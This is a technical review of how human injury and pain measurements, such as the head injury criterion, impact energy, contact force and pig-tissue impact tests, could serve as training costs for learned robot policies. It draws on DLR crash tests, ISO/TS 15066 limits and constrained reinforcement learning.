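# Human injury and pain measurements as costs for learned robot policies

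## How robot collisions are described and what a training cost is

Collision safety is the branch of robotics that studies what happens to a person when a robot strikes or presses on them, and how to keep the effects tolerable. Its evidence comes from crash-test dummies, animal tissue and volunteers, and standards bodies have used part of it to set limits on force, pressure and speed. Engineers usually enforce these limits by slowing or stopping a robot whose movements somebody else programmed. Many newer robots run on a learned policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses the next movement from sensor readings. It learns how to do this in training instead of following hand-written rules. For these robots, engineers could use injury data earlier, as a cost during training. A cost is a number, separate from the reward for doing the task, that training tries to keep low.

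### A blow to the hand

The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, briefly describes a robot accident. A maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. The description doesn't include the arm's speed, the force of the impact or a diagnosis.

Several measurements can describe a collision between a robot arm and a worker's hand. The robot's joint sensors can give the arm's speed at first contact. A force sensor can record the peak force, and a pressure-sensitive film can record the pressure, which is force divided by the area it acts on. The arm's kinetic energy in joules is half its moving mass times its speed squared, and part of that energy goes into compressing the hand. Afterwards, a doctor can check for tissue damage, and the worker can say how much it hurt. *Toward Trustworthy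 Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) adds the depth of deformation and the body part's acceleration, which matters most for the head.

Some of these quantities are much easier to obtain than others. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,080 tests in which a weighted pendulum, representing the robot, was swung into pig feet mounted on a second pendulum, representing a human arm. The force sensor took 300 readings a second, and the forces showed no interpretable pattern, possibly because the contacts were so short. The paper therefore leaves out force and reports energy, which can be calculated from just a mass and a speed.

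### Duration, recoil, shape and mass

A collision typically has two phases. The first is transient contact, a brief impact whose force depends mainly on the mass and speed of the colliding bodies. The second, which may not occur, is quasi-static contact, a slow or sustained pressing. The main reference for both is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization that lists force and pressure limits for each region of the body. It puts the boundary between the two phases at half a second, but the force can peak much sooner. If the hand is modeled as a spring with the mass and stiffness listed in the specification, a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg produces its greatest force about four milliseconds after first touch. Tissue tolerates short loads better than long ones, so the specification allows at least twice as much force in transient contact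 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

Collisions also differ in whether the hand can get away. In free contact, the hand recoils, and any sustained phase amounts to a push. In clamped contact, a table or wall holds the hand in place, and the sustained phase crushes it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that critical skin injuries from sharp objects occur at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamped contact.

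ISO/TS 15066 does not consistently separate how long a contact lasts from whether the body part can recoil. When a robot knocks a hand against a table, senses the collision and backs off at once, the contact is clamped but brief. One passage of the specification classes this contact as quasi-static because the hand could not recoil, but another reserves that term for contact that also lasts. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in the paper *ISO/TS 15066*, worked out five ways to assess this event, some against the stricter force limit and some against the looser one. OSHA's manual defines both "transient" and "quasi-static" by recoil alone. It is clearer to use "transient" and "quasi-static" only for duration, and "free" and "clamped" only for recoil, which gives four combinations that cover every case.

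In free contact, a person pushed by a robot may fall and hit the ground. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) classifies such secondary impacts as a separate contact scenario and cites dummy tests with service robots and mobility devices in which the predicted severe head injuries came from hitting the ground. A cost computed only at first contact would not account for these impacts.

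The shape of the part that hits the person also matters. A flat housing spreads a force over several square centimetres, while a screwdriver tip concentrates the same force on a few square millimetres. In the 2026 pendulum experiments, with the heavier of two simulated arms, cuts or abrasions began at about 2.7 joules for a wedge, 1.1 joules for a thin metal sheet and 0.8 joules for a corner-like edge. Kirschner and colleagues warn that such thresholds apply only to similar contact surfaces, since injury depends on how concentrated the energy is as well as how much there is. This is a problem for a learned policy because the same arm movement can be harmless with a sponge in the gripper and dangerous with a knife.

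Effective mass is the mass that a robot or a body part presents along the direction of impact, and it can't be found by weighing either one. A robot arm may weigh 20 kg, but if its joints yield easily in the direction of the blow, the person feels only a fraction of that. The fraction depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, which is why the usual formula takes the joint angles as an input. A policy can therefore make a collision milder without slowing down, by approaching in a posture that presents less mass.

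The effective mass of a human body part can also differ from its actual mass. Zanella and colleagues note that a median man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 lists 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs just under 10 kg but counts as 75 kg, roughly the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away. In the limiting case, a hand clamped against a wall behaves as if its mass were infinite. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, measured the effect of human-side mass in an earlier set of pendulum tests with pig feet. Tendon or bone was damaged in 5 of 360 impacts on a simulated arm of about 2.6 kg, and in 14 of 360 on an arm of about 6.4 kg.

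### Pain, minor injury and serious injury

A collision can cause pain that fades without any injury or visible tissue damage. Minor injuries include bruises, abrasions and shallow cuts. Fractures and brain injuries are serious and can cause permanent disability.

Insurance records give a rough idea of how often each occurs. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims with 1,516 diagnoses. Open wounds made up 21.6% of the diagnoses and bruises 20.1%, compared with 2.9% for fractures of the arm or hand and 2.2% for injuries inside the skull. These figures leave out pain that led to no claim. They also include strains and falls as well as blows; contact with objects or equipment accounted for 57.9% of claims.

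Claims with eight or more days off work made up 15% of all claims but 91% of the cost, and six cases of permanent total disability accounted for about half of all spending. Compensation payments are an imperfect measure of harm, and some of the most expensive cases were falls. Still, the pattern is a reason to avoid a training cost that counts every contact equally, because training would then focus mostly on preventing the many minor events and very little on preventing the few that cause life-changing injuries.

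The best-known scale for ranking injuries is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) first published in 1969 and still publishes. Coders record the type and location of each injury and give it a severity level that takes the threat to life into account. LOINC's *AIS Severity Score*, an entry in a catalogue of medical codes, lists the levels as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (maximal). Coders assign a 6 because of the injury itself, not simply because the patient died.

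The AIS is an ordinal scale, so it ranks injuries without fixing the distances between them. A ranking is enough for a hospital register but not for training, where costs are added together. If raw AIS scores were summed, six minor injuries would count the same as one maximal injury, even though the maximal injury is far worse. Someone therefore has to decide how much worse each level is than the one below it.

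It also has no level for a blow that only hurts. Kirschner and colleagues' 2026 experiments used a scheme from machinery safety that covers milder harm. Like the previous scale, it only ranks injuries. Class S0 means no visible injury and includes temporary pain. S1 is a reversible injury that needs first aid, such as a cut, and S2 is a reversible injury that needs a doctor, such as a fracture or a torn tendon. S3 is an irreversible injury, such as an amputation, and S4 is death.

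### Reward, cost and budget

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward at each step. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that movements that led to more reward become more likely. The policies of most interest here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how most VLAs start by imitating recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can follow. The paper gives a standard formulation of the manipulation problem that has a reward function but no separate term for harm.

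One could simply subtract harm from the reward. But by how much? If a wiped table earns one point, the designer has to say how many points a bruise is worth, and a poor guess yields either a reckless robot or one that never moves. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces that guess with a budget. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ for the cost at the same step, $\pi$ for the policy and $d$ for the budget. The problem is then

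$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The goal is a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the average total cost of an episode, one complete attempt at the task, within the budget.

A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price. Training maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and it updates the price as it goes:

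$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big),$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average total cost of recent episodes and $\eta$ is a small step size. Say the cost is joules delivered to a person and the budget is 2 joules per episode. If recent episodes average 5, the price goes up, and fast movements near the person stop paying. Once the average drops below 2 the price comes down again, and the policy can recover some speed.

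A limit on average energy can allow rare but severe blows. A policy can meet a budget of 0.1 joules per episode while delivering one 10-joule blow in every hundred episodes, and 10 joules was about the median energy of the tendon injuries in the 2026 experiments with the steeper angle of impact. A cost that rises faster than energy would restrict such blows more tightly, as would a second constraint that applies only to severe events. Neither would guarantee that the trained policy is safe, so the robot would still need a safety filter, a separate program that overrides dangerous commands.

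Training for safety is still useful when the filter stays in place. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that safety should shape the policy early, because when a planner keeps proposing unsafe motion, a filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly, sacrifice performance or find no safe command at all. They also define a margin that could be used to build a cost, equal to one minus the ratio of the contact force to the allowed force. With a limit of 100 newtons, a contact of 50 newtons leaves a margin of 0.5, and one of 150 newtons gives −0.5. Because the margin keeps falling as the force increases, it could support a graded cost, which is one that grows with the severity of the contact. A cost of 1 for any forbidden contact and 0 otherwise would be the same for a graze and a broken finger.

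### What a good cost would have to do

Two questions follow. Can a measure of pain or injury serve as $c_t$? And what does a simulator have to get right before the resulting number means anything? A usable measure should meet four demands:

- it varies over the range in which the robot operates;
- it puts events in order of harm;
- a computer can calculate it during training;
- it has a tie to data from human beings.

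In the 2024 pendulum tests, Kirschner and colleagues found tendon or bone damage in roughly 0.5% to 5% of impacts at speeds up to 2 metres per second, depending on the impactor and the simulated arm. They found none at speeds up to 1 metre per second. A cost based on this damage would therefore be zero for every contact by a slow robot, and training could not reduce it. Skin cuts would be more useful because they also occurred at lower speeds, but at speeds up to 0.5 metres per second only one of the six combinations of impactor and arm produced any.

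Energy alone is an unreliable way to rank collisions by harm. At the steeper angle in the 2026 experiments, the median energy rose with severity, from 4.7 joules for impacts without injury to 7.8 for cuts and abrasions and 9.9 for tendon injuries, though there were only six tendon injuries. The ranges overlapped heavily, however: a quarter of the impacts without injury carried more than 8.6 joules, and a quarter of the cuts and abrasions came from less than 3.9. Much of the overlap presumably reflects impactor shape, since these figures pool all three impactors. If so, a training cost that includes energy but not shape will often rank two collisions in the wrong order.

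Accounting for shape makes the calculation harder. Pressure requires a contact area, and force requires a model of how the robot and tissue deform together, whereas the robot's kinetic energy just before impact requires neither. On this evidence, the measures that are easiest to compute are not the ones that track harm most closely.

Researchers can ask volunteers to report when a blunt probe starts to hurt, but they cannot seriously injure them, so most of the evidence from living people concerns mild harm. The earlier studies that Kirschner and colleagues tabulated in 2024 all used blunt impactors. For cuts and fractures, researchers rely on cadavers, dummies, simulations and animals, and they have to justify each substitute separately. Kirschner and colleagues, for example, measured thresholds on pig skin. Because pig skin is robust, they expect human thresholds to be no higher, but this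 does not establish how much lower they might be.

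## The German Aerospace Center crash tests and the head injury criterion

Car makers faced the same problem decades ago, because they could not seriously injure volunteers to test dashboard padding. Their main substitute is the crash-test dummy, and the number they most often compute from its head measurements is the head injury criterion (HIC). HIC was also the first car-crash measure that robotics researchers adopted.

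HIC dates from 1971, when Versace refined an earlier severity index by Gadd. An accelerometer in the dummy's head records the acceleration $a(t)$ in units of $g$, or 9.81 m/s². Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, in *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts*, use the version with a 36-millisecond window:

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1<t_2}\ (t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5},\qquad t_2-t_1\le 36\ \text{ms}.$$

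The head injury criterion (HIC) is calculated from the head's average acceleration, in g, over an interval of at most 36 ms. That average is raised to the power 2.5 and multiplied by the interval's length in seconds, and the HIC is the largest result over all such intervals. A steady 100 g for 10 ms gives an HIC of 1,000. Doubling the duration would double the HIC, but doubling the acceleration would multiply it by 5.7 because of the exponent.

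The usual limit for the head injury criterion is 1,000. EuroNCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, classes values up to 650 as very low injury. On the charts in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger), 650 corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury (AIS 3 or above) and 1,000 to a 20% risk.

An injury risk curve gives a probability for every value of HIC. The same researchers took theirs from a 1997 publication by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, and the probabilities they report fit this formula:

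$$p(\text{AIS}\ge 3)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(3.39+\dfrac{200}{\mathrm{HIC}}-0.00372\,\mathrm{HIC}\right)}.$$

The formula gives a 1.2% risk at an HIC of 135, 3.6% at 246, and about 22% at 650, where it is more than four times the EuroNCAP figure. The probabilities therefore depend heavily on the mapping from HIC to risk, and a designer who wants to put "probability of serious injury" into a training cost would have to choose one.

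### A unit error in 2004

Bicchi and Tonietti, and separately Zinn and colleagues, brought HIC into robotics in 2004. Both groups were designing arms with compliant joints and used HIC to estimate the harm from a rigid blow by a robot moving at 1 to 2 metres per second.

Both also entered the acceleration in m/s² instead of in g, which inflates the result by a factor of $9.81^{2.5}$, or about 300. A blow with a true HIC of 10 would come out at 3,000, three times the limit for cars. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) report in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that they published the first correction in 2007 and that Bicchi's group and another group followed in 2008. Units in this literature still need checking. For example, one proposed limit of 100 for contact between humans and robots uses metres and seconds, and equals only about 0.3 in the standard units.

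### Hitting dummies with robots

In 2007 three researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) took a robot arm to the crash-test facility of the German Automobile Club to measure the head injury criterion (HIC) it produces. Their first report, *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007), covers unexpected frontal blows by a rigid object and excludes sharp edges.

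The arm was the DLR Lightweight Robot III, which weighs 14 kg, reaches 1.1 metres and was built for physical contact with people. In the chosen posture its effective mass was about 4 kg. The arm struck a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crash tests, at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Every measure for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of EuroNCAP's "very low" band. Haddadin and colleagues write that the results surprised them and other robot specialists, but not the automobile club's staff. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 metres per second.

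Because certified tests cost up to 1,000 euros per impact, the group built a simplified head that reproduced the dummy's HIC values and contact forces. To see how a robot's mass affects head injury, they hit this head with three industrial arms weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, whose effective masses in the direction of impact were 12, 67 and 1,870 kg. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, the highest estimated risk of serious injury was about 0.15%, which corresponds to an HIC of roughly 60. The 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots gave almost the same values. At 2.9 and 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot produced HIC values of only 135 and 246.

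The 54 kg robot did less harm than the 14 kg one. The heavier robot's tool sits on a safety flange that breaks away on contact, so only 1.4 kg took part in the collision.

Haddadin and colleagues also let the lightweight arm hit a volunteer in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second and in the head at up to 1.5. The arm was programmed to keep moving after contact, but they observed no injury. One volunteer can't represent children or frail people, but the result agrees with the dummy tests.

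The group also had the 2,350 kg robot kick a football at its maximum joint speed. The ball landed only 2 metres away, so the kick was gentle enough that few people would fear it, regardless of the kicker's mass.

### Why mass stops mattering

The result is less strange once the collision is written as two masses with a spring between them. Let $m$ be the mass of the head, $M$ the effective mass of the robot, $K$ the stiffness of the contact and $v$ the speed at which they meet. For a rigid robot, $K$ is mainly the stiffness of the struck part of the head. As the spring compresses, it pushes the head forwards and the robot back. Solving the equations of motion gives the greatest force:

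$$F_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{Mm}{M+m}}\ \sqrt{K}\ v .$$

The fraction $Mm/(M+m)$ grows at first as the robot gets heavier, because a heavier robot loses less speed when it hits the head. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, it loses almost no speed, so adding more mass has little effect. The fraction then approaches $m$, and the force approaches $\sqrt{Km}\,v$, which doesn't depend on the robot's mass. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that an effective mass of about 17 kg already produces 90% of the greatest possible force.

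At 2 metres per second, the largest robot's effective mass carries about 3,700 joules, but only about 8 of those joules go into compressing the contact with a 4 kg head, because the head moves out of the way. The DLR group compares this to a person running into a rigid wall at that speed, which is a fairly fast walking pace. The collision would hurt, but how much would not depend on the wall's mass.

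Speed has no such ceiling. Wampler and Gao, who also questioned whether HIC suits robots, gave a closed-form result for HIC in a mass-spring collision. To derive it, note that the head's acceleration follows half a sine wave. The HIC is largest when the window covers roughly the middle two thirds of the contact. Provided that window is shorter than 36 ms,

$$\mathrm{HIC}\approx 1.30\left(\frac{v}{g}\right)^{5/2}\left(\frac{K}{m}\right)^{3/4}\left(\frac{M}{M+m}\right)^{7/4}.$$

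The robot's mass affects HIC only through the last factor, which never exceeds 1. Doubling the speed always multiplies HIC by 5.7.

Suppose, for example, that a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg hits a 4 kg head at 2 metres per second. With a stiffness of 250,000 newtons per metre, the contact lasts about 9 ms, in line with the 6 to 10 ms in the DLR recordings.

- The speed factor is $(2/9.81)^{5/2}\approx 0.0188$.
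- The stiffness factor is $(62{,}500)^{3/4}\approx 3{,}950$.
- The mass factor is $(4/8)^{7/4}\approx 0.297$.

Multiplying these by 1.30 gives an HIC of about 29. The group's simulation of the lightweight arm gave 28.8, so the simple model is adequate here. Replacing the arm with one of 1,870 kg, nearly 500 times the mass, raises the HIC to 96, a little over three times as high. Slowing the original arm to 1 metre per second cuts the HIC to 5.

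The model overestimates HIC for heavy robots at 2 metres per second, where the tests gave about 60 at most. It predicts that HIC rises by a factor of 1.84 between the two fastest tests on the simplified head, close to the measured 1.82. But in *The “DLR Crash Report”* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2009), for which the group returned to certified equipment, the 235 kg robot produced an HIC slightly above 650 at 4.2 metres per second. Extrapolating from the simplified head would have given about 340. The formula and the simplified head are therefore unreliable for predicting HIC above the speeds at which they were checked.

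In the DLR tests, the force peak was practically over before the torque in the robot's joints began to rise. The researchers tried their collision detection, and then an almost ideal version triggered by an accelerometer at the point of impact. Neither changed the injury measures, because the motors couldn't remove the energy quickly enough. Softer joints didn't help either, though padding did. Simulations with three different joint stiffnesses all gave an HIC of 28.8. A policy trained to minimize HIC could therefore reduce it only through what it does before contact, mainly by slowing down.

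### Jaws, chests and clamped heads

An impact with a low HIC can still break facial bones. The DLR group recorded contact forces in the kilonewton range, enough to fracture some of these bones, so they switched from acceleration to fracture force, the force at which a particular bone breaks. They used 660 newtons for the upper jaw. They calculated that a heavy robot moving at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second could break every facial and cranial bone they considered except the frontal bone of the forehead, which should withstand about 2 metres per second.

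These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. The group used the highest bone stiffness it found in the literature and thinks the result may be too strict by a factor of two. In cadaver tests that dropped heads on the ground, fractures were unusual below 50 joules, and a fall at 2 metres per second involves about 10. But a small impactor has fractured a frontal bone at 37 joules, and forces of 2 to 3 kilonewtons can cause a fracture when the contact area is small. So it is fairly well supported that a free, blunt blow at 2 metres per second won't break the forehead, but much less certain that it won't break the jaw.

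A heavy robot can load the neck because it keeps moving after the first impact and drags the head with it while the trunk lags behind. The second part of *The “DLR Crash Report”* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues) describes tests of this effect with the 2,350 kg robot. Neck forces reached the "very high" injury band only above 4 metres per second, and no neck measure was significant at speeds up to 2 metres per second. However, the Hybrid III dummy's neck is stiffer than a human one and predicts neck injury only to a certain extent.

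The chest fared worse than the head. Its main measure, the compression criterion, is how far the breastbone is pushed in. A blow from the largest robot compressed the chest for more than 150 ms, against about 5 ms of contact for the head, because the heavy trunk is slow to move away. At 2 metres per second, compression rose from the "very low" band into the "low" one. At about 4 metres per second it reached "very high" for both the 235 kg and the 2,350 kg robots, even though nothing was clamping the dummy. Haddadin and colleagues call this compression potentially lethal. Judged by the head measurements alone, these robots would have seemed fairly harmless at that speed.

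Clamping removes the protection that saturation gives. With the head held against a wall, $m$ is in effect infinite, and the force in the spring model becomes $\sqrt{KM}\,v$, which grows without limit as the robot's mass $M$ increases. The table shows the DLR group's simulation results for clamped body parts at 2 metres per second, with each robot braking as hard as it can.

| Robot | Effective mass | Force on the upper jaw | Chest compression |
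|---|---|---|---|
| DLR arm, 14 kg | 4 kg | 1.2 kN | 14 mm |
| Industrial arm, 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 31 mm |
| Industrial arm, 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN | 66 mm |
| Industrial arm, 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN | 228 mm |

All four forces exceed the 0.66 kN that breaks the jaw. The chest values range from no injury for the two lighter robots to the maximal AIS level for the heaviest. At 1 metre per second, the DLR arm would produce 0.6 kN at the jaw, just under the fracture force, so a light robot can still move safely at a usable speed. To illustrate the danger, the group used the 235 kg robot to crack a coconut, which breaks at about the same force as the frontal bone.

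Slow clamping can also be dangerous. When an arm is almost fully outstretched, modest torques in its joints can produce a very large force along its length, much as a nearly straight leg can push harder than a bent one. In theory, a perfectly rigid robot could break a clamped jaw this way, starting from more than 27 cm before full stretch. Collision detection shrinks this dangerous region to about 2 cm. In tests with the real lightweight arm, neither the dummy's head nor its chest reached its tolerance, partly because the robot shut down when its joints were overloaded. HIC would not detect this danger, because a slowly crushed head hardly accelerates and its HIC stays close to zero.

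### HIC as a training cost

Suppose a designer divides HIC by its limit of 1,000 and uses the result as the cost of a blow to the head. For the 4 kg arm in the example above, the cost would be 0.0002 at 0.25 metres per second, 0.005 at 1 and 0.029 at 2. The robot's whole range of working speeds would fall within the bottom 3% of the scale, so training would barely favour a gentle touch over a blow at walking speed.

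Using the risk curve instead makes the problem worse. An HIC of 60 corresponds to a risk of serious injury of about one in 700. Halving the speed lowers the HIC to about 11, where the formula gives a risk of less than one in a billion. No training run would detect that difference. No data supports it either, because the curve was fitted to separate life-threatening car crashes from survivable ones and was not meant to describe minor impacts.

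Dividing HIC by 10 instead of 1,000 would give training a usable signal, because HIC rises steeply with speed. But for a given head and contact surface, the cost would then be little more than speed to the power 2.5, multiplied by a factor for mass. The car-crash data that made HIC attractive wouldn't support any of the distinctions this cost would make. A designer who wants to penalise speed can do so directly, without HIC.

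Rescaling also can't correct the order in which HIC ranks collisions. When the 4 kg arm hits the forehead at 2 metres per second, the HIC is about 29 and the force is 1.4 kilonewtons, which the frontal bone should survive. The upper jaw is less stiff, at around 100,000 newtons per metre, so the same blow there gives an HIC of only 14 and a lower force of about 890 newtons, but that is above the jaw's fracture force. A cost based on HIC is therefore about half as high for the likely fracture as for the blow that probably breaks nothing, and it is zero if the arm slowly pins the head against a wall.

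Haddadin and colleagues concluded that HIC and similar criteria are not appropriate measures of injury for robots working with people, and recommended contact force and compression instead. That conclusion looks right for arms moving at up to about 2 metres per second, because HIC values are low at those speeds and HIC doesn't capture the injuries that are still possible.

### Faster robots and smaller people

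The DLR tests used fixed-base robots and an adult dummy. Delivery robots, motorised wheelchairs and humanoids can move faster, and some of the people around them are children.

Researchers in Biel, Switzerland, drove a wheeled mobility device into a dummy representing a child of three to five. The device weighed 133 kg with a passenger dummy on board. When it struck the child dummy's head, the HIC over a 15 ms window was very low at 1 metre per second (10) and at 1.5 (44). At 3.1 metres per second it was 549, which corresponds to an estimated 14% risk of serious injury, compared with the car industry's cut-off of 5%. The device was far lighter than DLR's largest robot and moved more slowly than that robot did in its fastest test on the simplified head, but it produced more than twice the HIC.

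Tripling the speed multiplied HIC by 55, whereas the spring formula predicts a factor of about 16. A contact that stiffens as it compresses would have this effect, though a change in how the dummy was struck could also contribute. Either way, a cost function based on the formula and checked at 1 metre per second would badly underestimate HIC at 3 metres per second.

Chest impacts at the top speed were even more serious. The estimated risk of serious injury was 51% with the 133 kg device and 32% with a 60 kg version, although data on chest injuries in young children are scarce. The tests showed no significant risk of chest injury at 1 or 1.5 metres per second.

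When the impact knocked the child dummy over, its head hit the concrete hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not in 7 of 14 trials. For the adult dummy, this happened in 1 of 3. The danger did not depend on a fast collision. These falls are the best case for keeping HIC in a training cost, because a head striking concrete is close to what the measure was designed for and the values are high enough to matter. But the simulator would need a believable model of when people lose their balance, since a dummy, unlike a person, can't try to stay on its feet.

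A humanoid can also fall on somebody. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from publications, demonstration reports and online videos. Falling onto a person was the most common type, with 18 events, followed by strikes from an arm or torso, with 15. These figures reflect what people filmed or wrote about, so they don't measure how often such accidents occur in normal use. They suggest that a cost function based only on the robot's hands would miss many hazards.

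A rough calculation puts falls well outside the range of the DLR conclusion. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall topples from rest like a uniform rod, its top is moving at about 4.5 metres per second when it has dropped to a height of 1 metre. That is more than twice the speed below which a free head seems safe from serious injury, though it is only an indication, because a real robot would bend, step or try to recover. A person who was already on the floor could also be clamped.

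The forces humanoids produce are now also at issue in a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company whose humanoids run on a VLA called Helix. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that he says he had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull." The complaint bases this on forces the Figure 02 robot produced during testing, according to the blogger Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

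None of these allegations had been tested at trial as of December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). A Figure spokesperson said that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his claims in court. If the case goes to trial, HIC may not do much to settle the central technical claim, because whether a blow can fracture a skull depends on its force, the area it acts on and whether the head can move away.

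## Tissue impact tests and a controller that uses them

Crash-test dummies record acceleration, force and compression, but they can't show whether a screwdriver would cut a finger. Researchers study such injuries by hitting animal tissue with weights of known mass, speed and shape, then inspecting the damage.

### From dropped weights to a speed limit

In *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (2012), Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues put the results of such tests into a robot's controller. They dropped impactors on pig tissue and recorded the injury caused by each combination of mass, speed and contact shape. Medical centres helped with the early injury analyses, according to *Injury Biomechanics and Safety*, a page by the Technical University of Munich group that continues this work. The group collected the results in an injury database.

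The database is like a set of charts, one for each contact shape, that plot speed against effective mass. Each test is a point labelled with the injury it caused. Once someone decides which injuries are unacceptable, they can draw a line below the points where those injuries occurred. The line gives a maximum speed for each effective mass.

The safe motion unit is the part of the controller that reads this line. In each control cycle, the controller

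1. takes the point on the robot that could hit the person and the direction of the blow;
2. calculates the robot's effective mass in that direction from its current posture;
3. looks up the maximum speed for that mass and contact shape;
4. slows the robot to that speed if it is moving faster.

If the limit for a sharp contact with a clamped finger is 0.05 joules, about the lowest value in the Munich group's later data, a robot with an effective mass of 6 kg could move at up to 0.13 metres per second, one of 3 kg at up to 0.18 and one of 1.5 kg at up to 0.26. The same arm could move faster in a posture that lowers its effective mass, which a fixed speed cap would not allow.

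*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* compares the two approaches in simulation, using recorded movements of six people working at a table. With a version of the safe motion unit adapted to newer energy limits, the arm completed about 80% of the motion it would have completed with no safety limit, compared with 39% under a fixed speed cap of 0.25 metres per second.

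The framework's developers also criticise the method's assumptions. The controller needs the exact location and direction of the impact, which aren't available in practice, and it treats the person as standing still. A later proposal averages the effective mass over all possible directions, but this gives no guarantee for the worst direction. These problems are serious for a safety filter but matter less for a training cost, because a simulator provides the point, direction and relative speed of every contact.

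### Stress and energy density in the skin

Minor injuries can be predicted by looking up test results or by calculating what happens inside the skin. In *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics* (2011), Park, Haddadin and colleagues model the robot as a sphere, with or without padding, that strikes a skull covered by 3 mm of scalp. They use the masses, the speed, the curvature and the stiffness of each layer to calculate how deeply the surfaces press into each other and the resulting compressive stress, $\sigma_c$.

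Two quantities then indicate injury. Tensile stress, $\sigma_t$, stretches the skin at the rim of the contact area and can tear it. Energy density, $e$, is the energy absorbed per unit of contact area, and the authors use it to predict bruises:

$$\sigma_t=\frac{1-2\nu}{3}\,\sigma_c,\qquad e=\int_0^{\delta_{\max}}\sigma_c(\delta)\,d\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the depth of penetration, and $\nu$ is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. The authors use 0.42 for the scalp, which makes tensile stress about a nineteenth of compressive stress. They set the limits at 1 megapascal of tensile stress for a tear and 2.52 joules per square centimetre for a bruise.

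In the simulated impacts, bruising occurred before tearing. With a 10 kg effective mass, a speed of 2 metres per second and a radius of 15 mm, 10 mm of well-chosen foam prevented tearing but not bruising. About 15 mm prevented both if the stiffness was right. Very soft foam compressed fully, so the hard robot behind it still struck the tissue, while very stiff foam hardly cushioned the impact.

Energy density is attractive as a cost because it rises smoothly with severity and accounts for the greater harm a joule does on a smaller area. But the evidence for the two limits is weaker than the evidence for the mechanics. Park and colleagues compared their model with earlier experiments on human cadavers, and it reproduced the force well until the skull broke. That comparison tests the calculated force, not whether skin tears at 1 megapascal or bruises at 2.52 joules per square centimetre. The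 stress formula also fails when the impactor's radius is smaller than the contact area, so it doesn't apply to a screwdriver tip or the corner of a metal part.

### Sharp objects and clamped fingers

For sharp shapes, the main evidence comes from *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024). Its tests used pig dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, in place of human fingers. A rig dropped a weight of 0.5 to 8 kg on each claw at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The weight had one of three aluminium tips: a 90-degree wedge, a 90-degree corner (called an "edge" in the paper) or a sheet 1.5 mm thick. All three had slightly smoothed, unsharpened edges.

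The team struck 117 claws at three places each, for a total of 351 impacts. They first looked for imprints and cuts on the skin, then opened each claw to check for damage to muscle and bone. The wedge caused only imprints and cuts. The corner also injured muscle at speeds above 1 metre per second, even with a weight of 0.6 kg. The sheet damaged bone above the same speed with a weight of 2.6 kg.

The weight stayed on the claw after the impact, but the impact force was 6 to 30 times the force of the resting weight, so Kirschner and colleagues attribute the injuries to the impact. Their data describe brief clamped contact and can't justify a cost on slow crushing.

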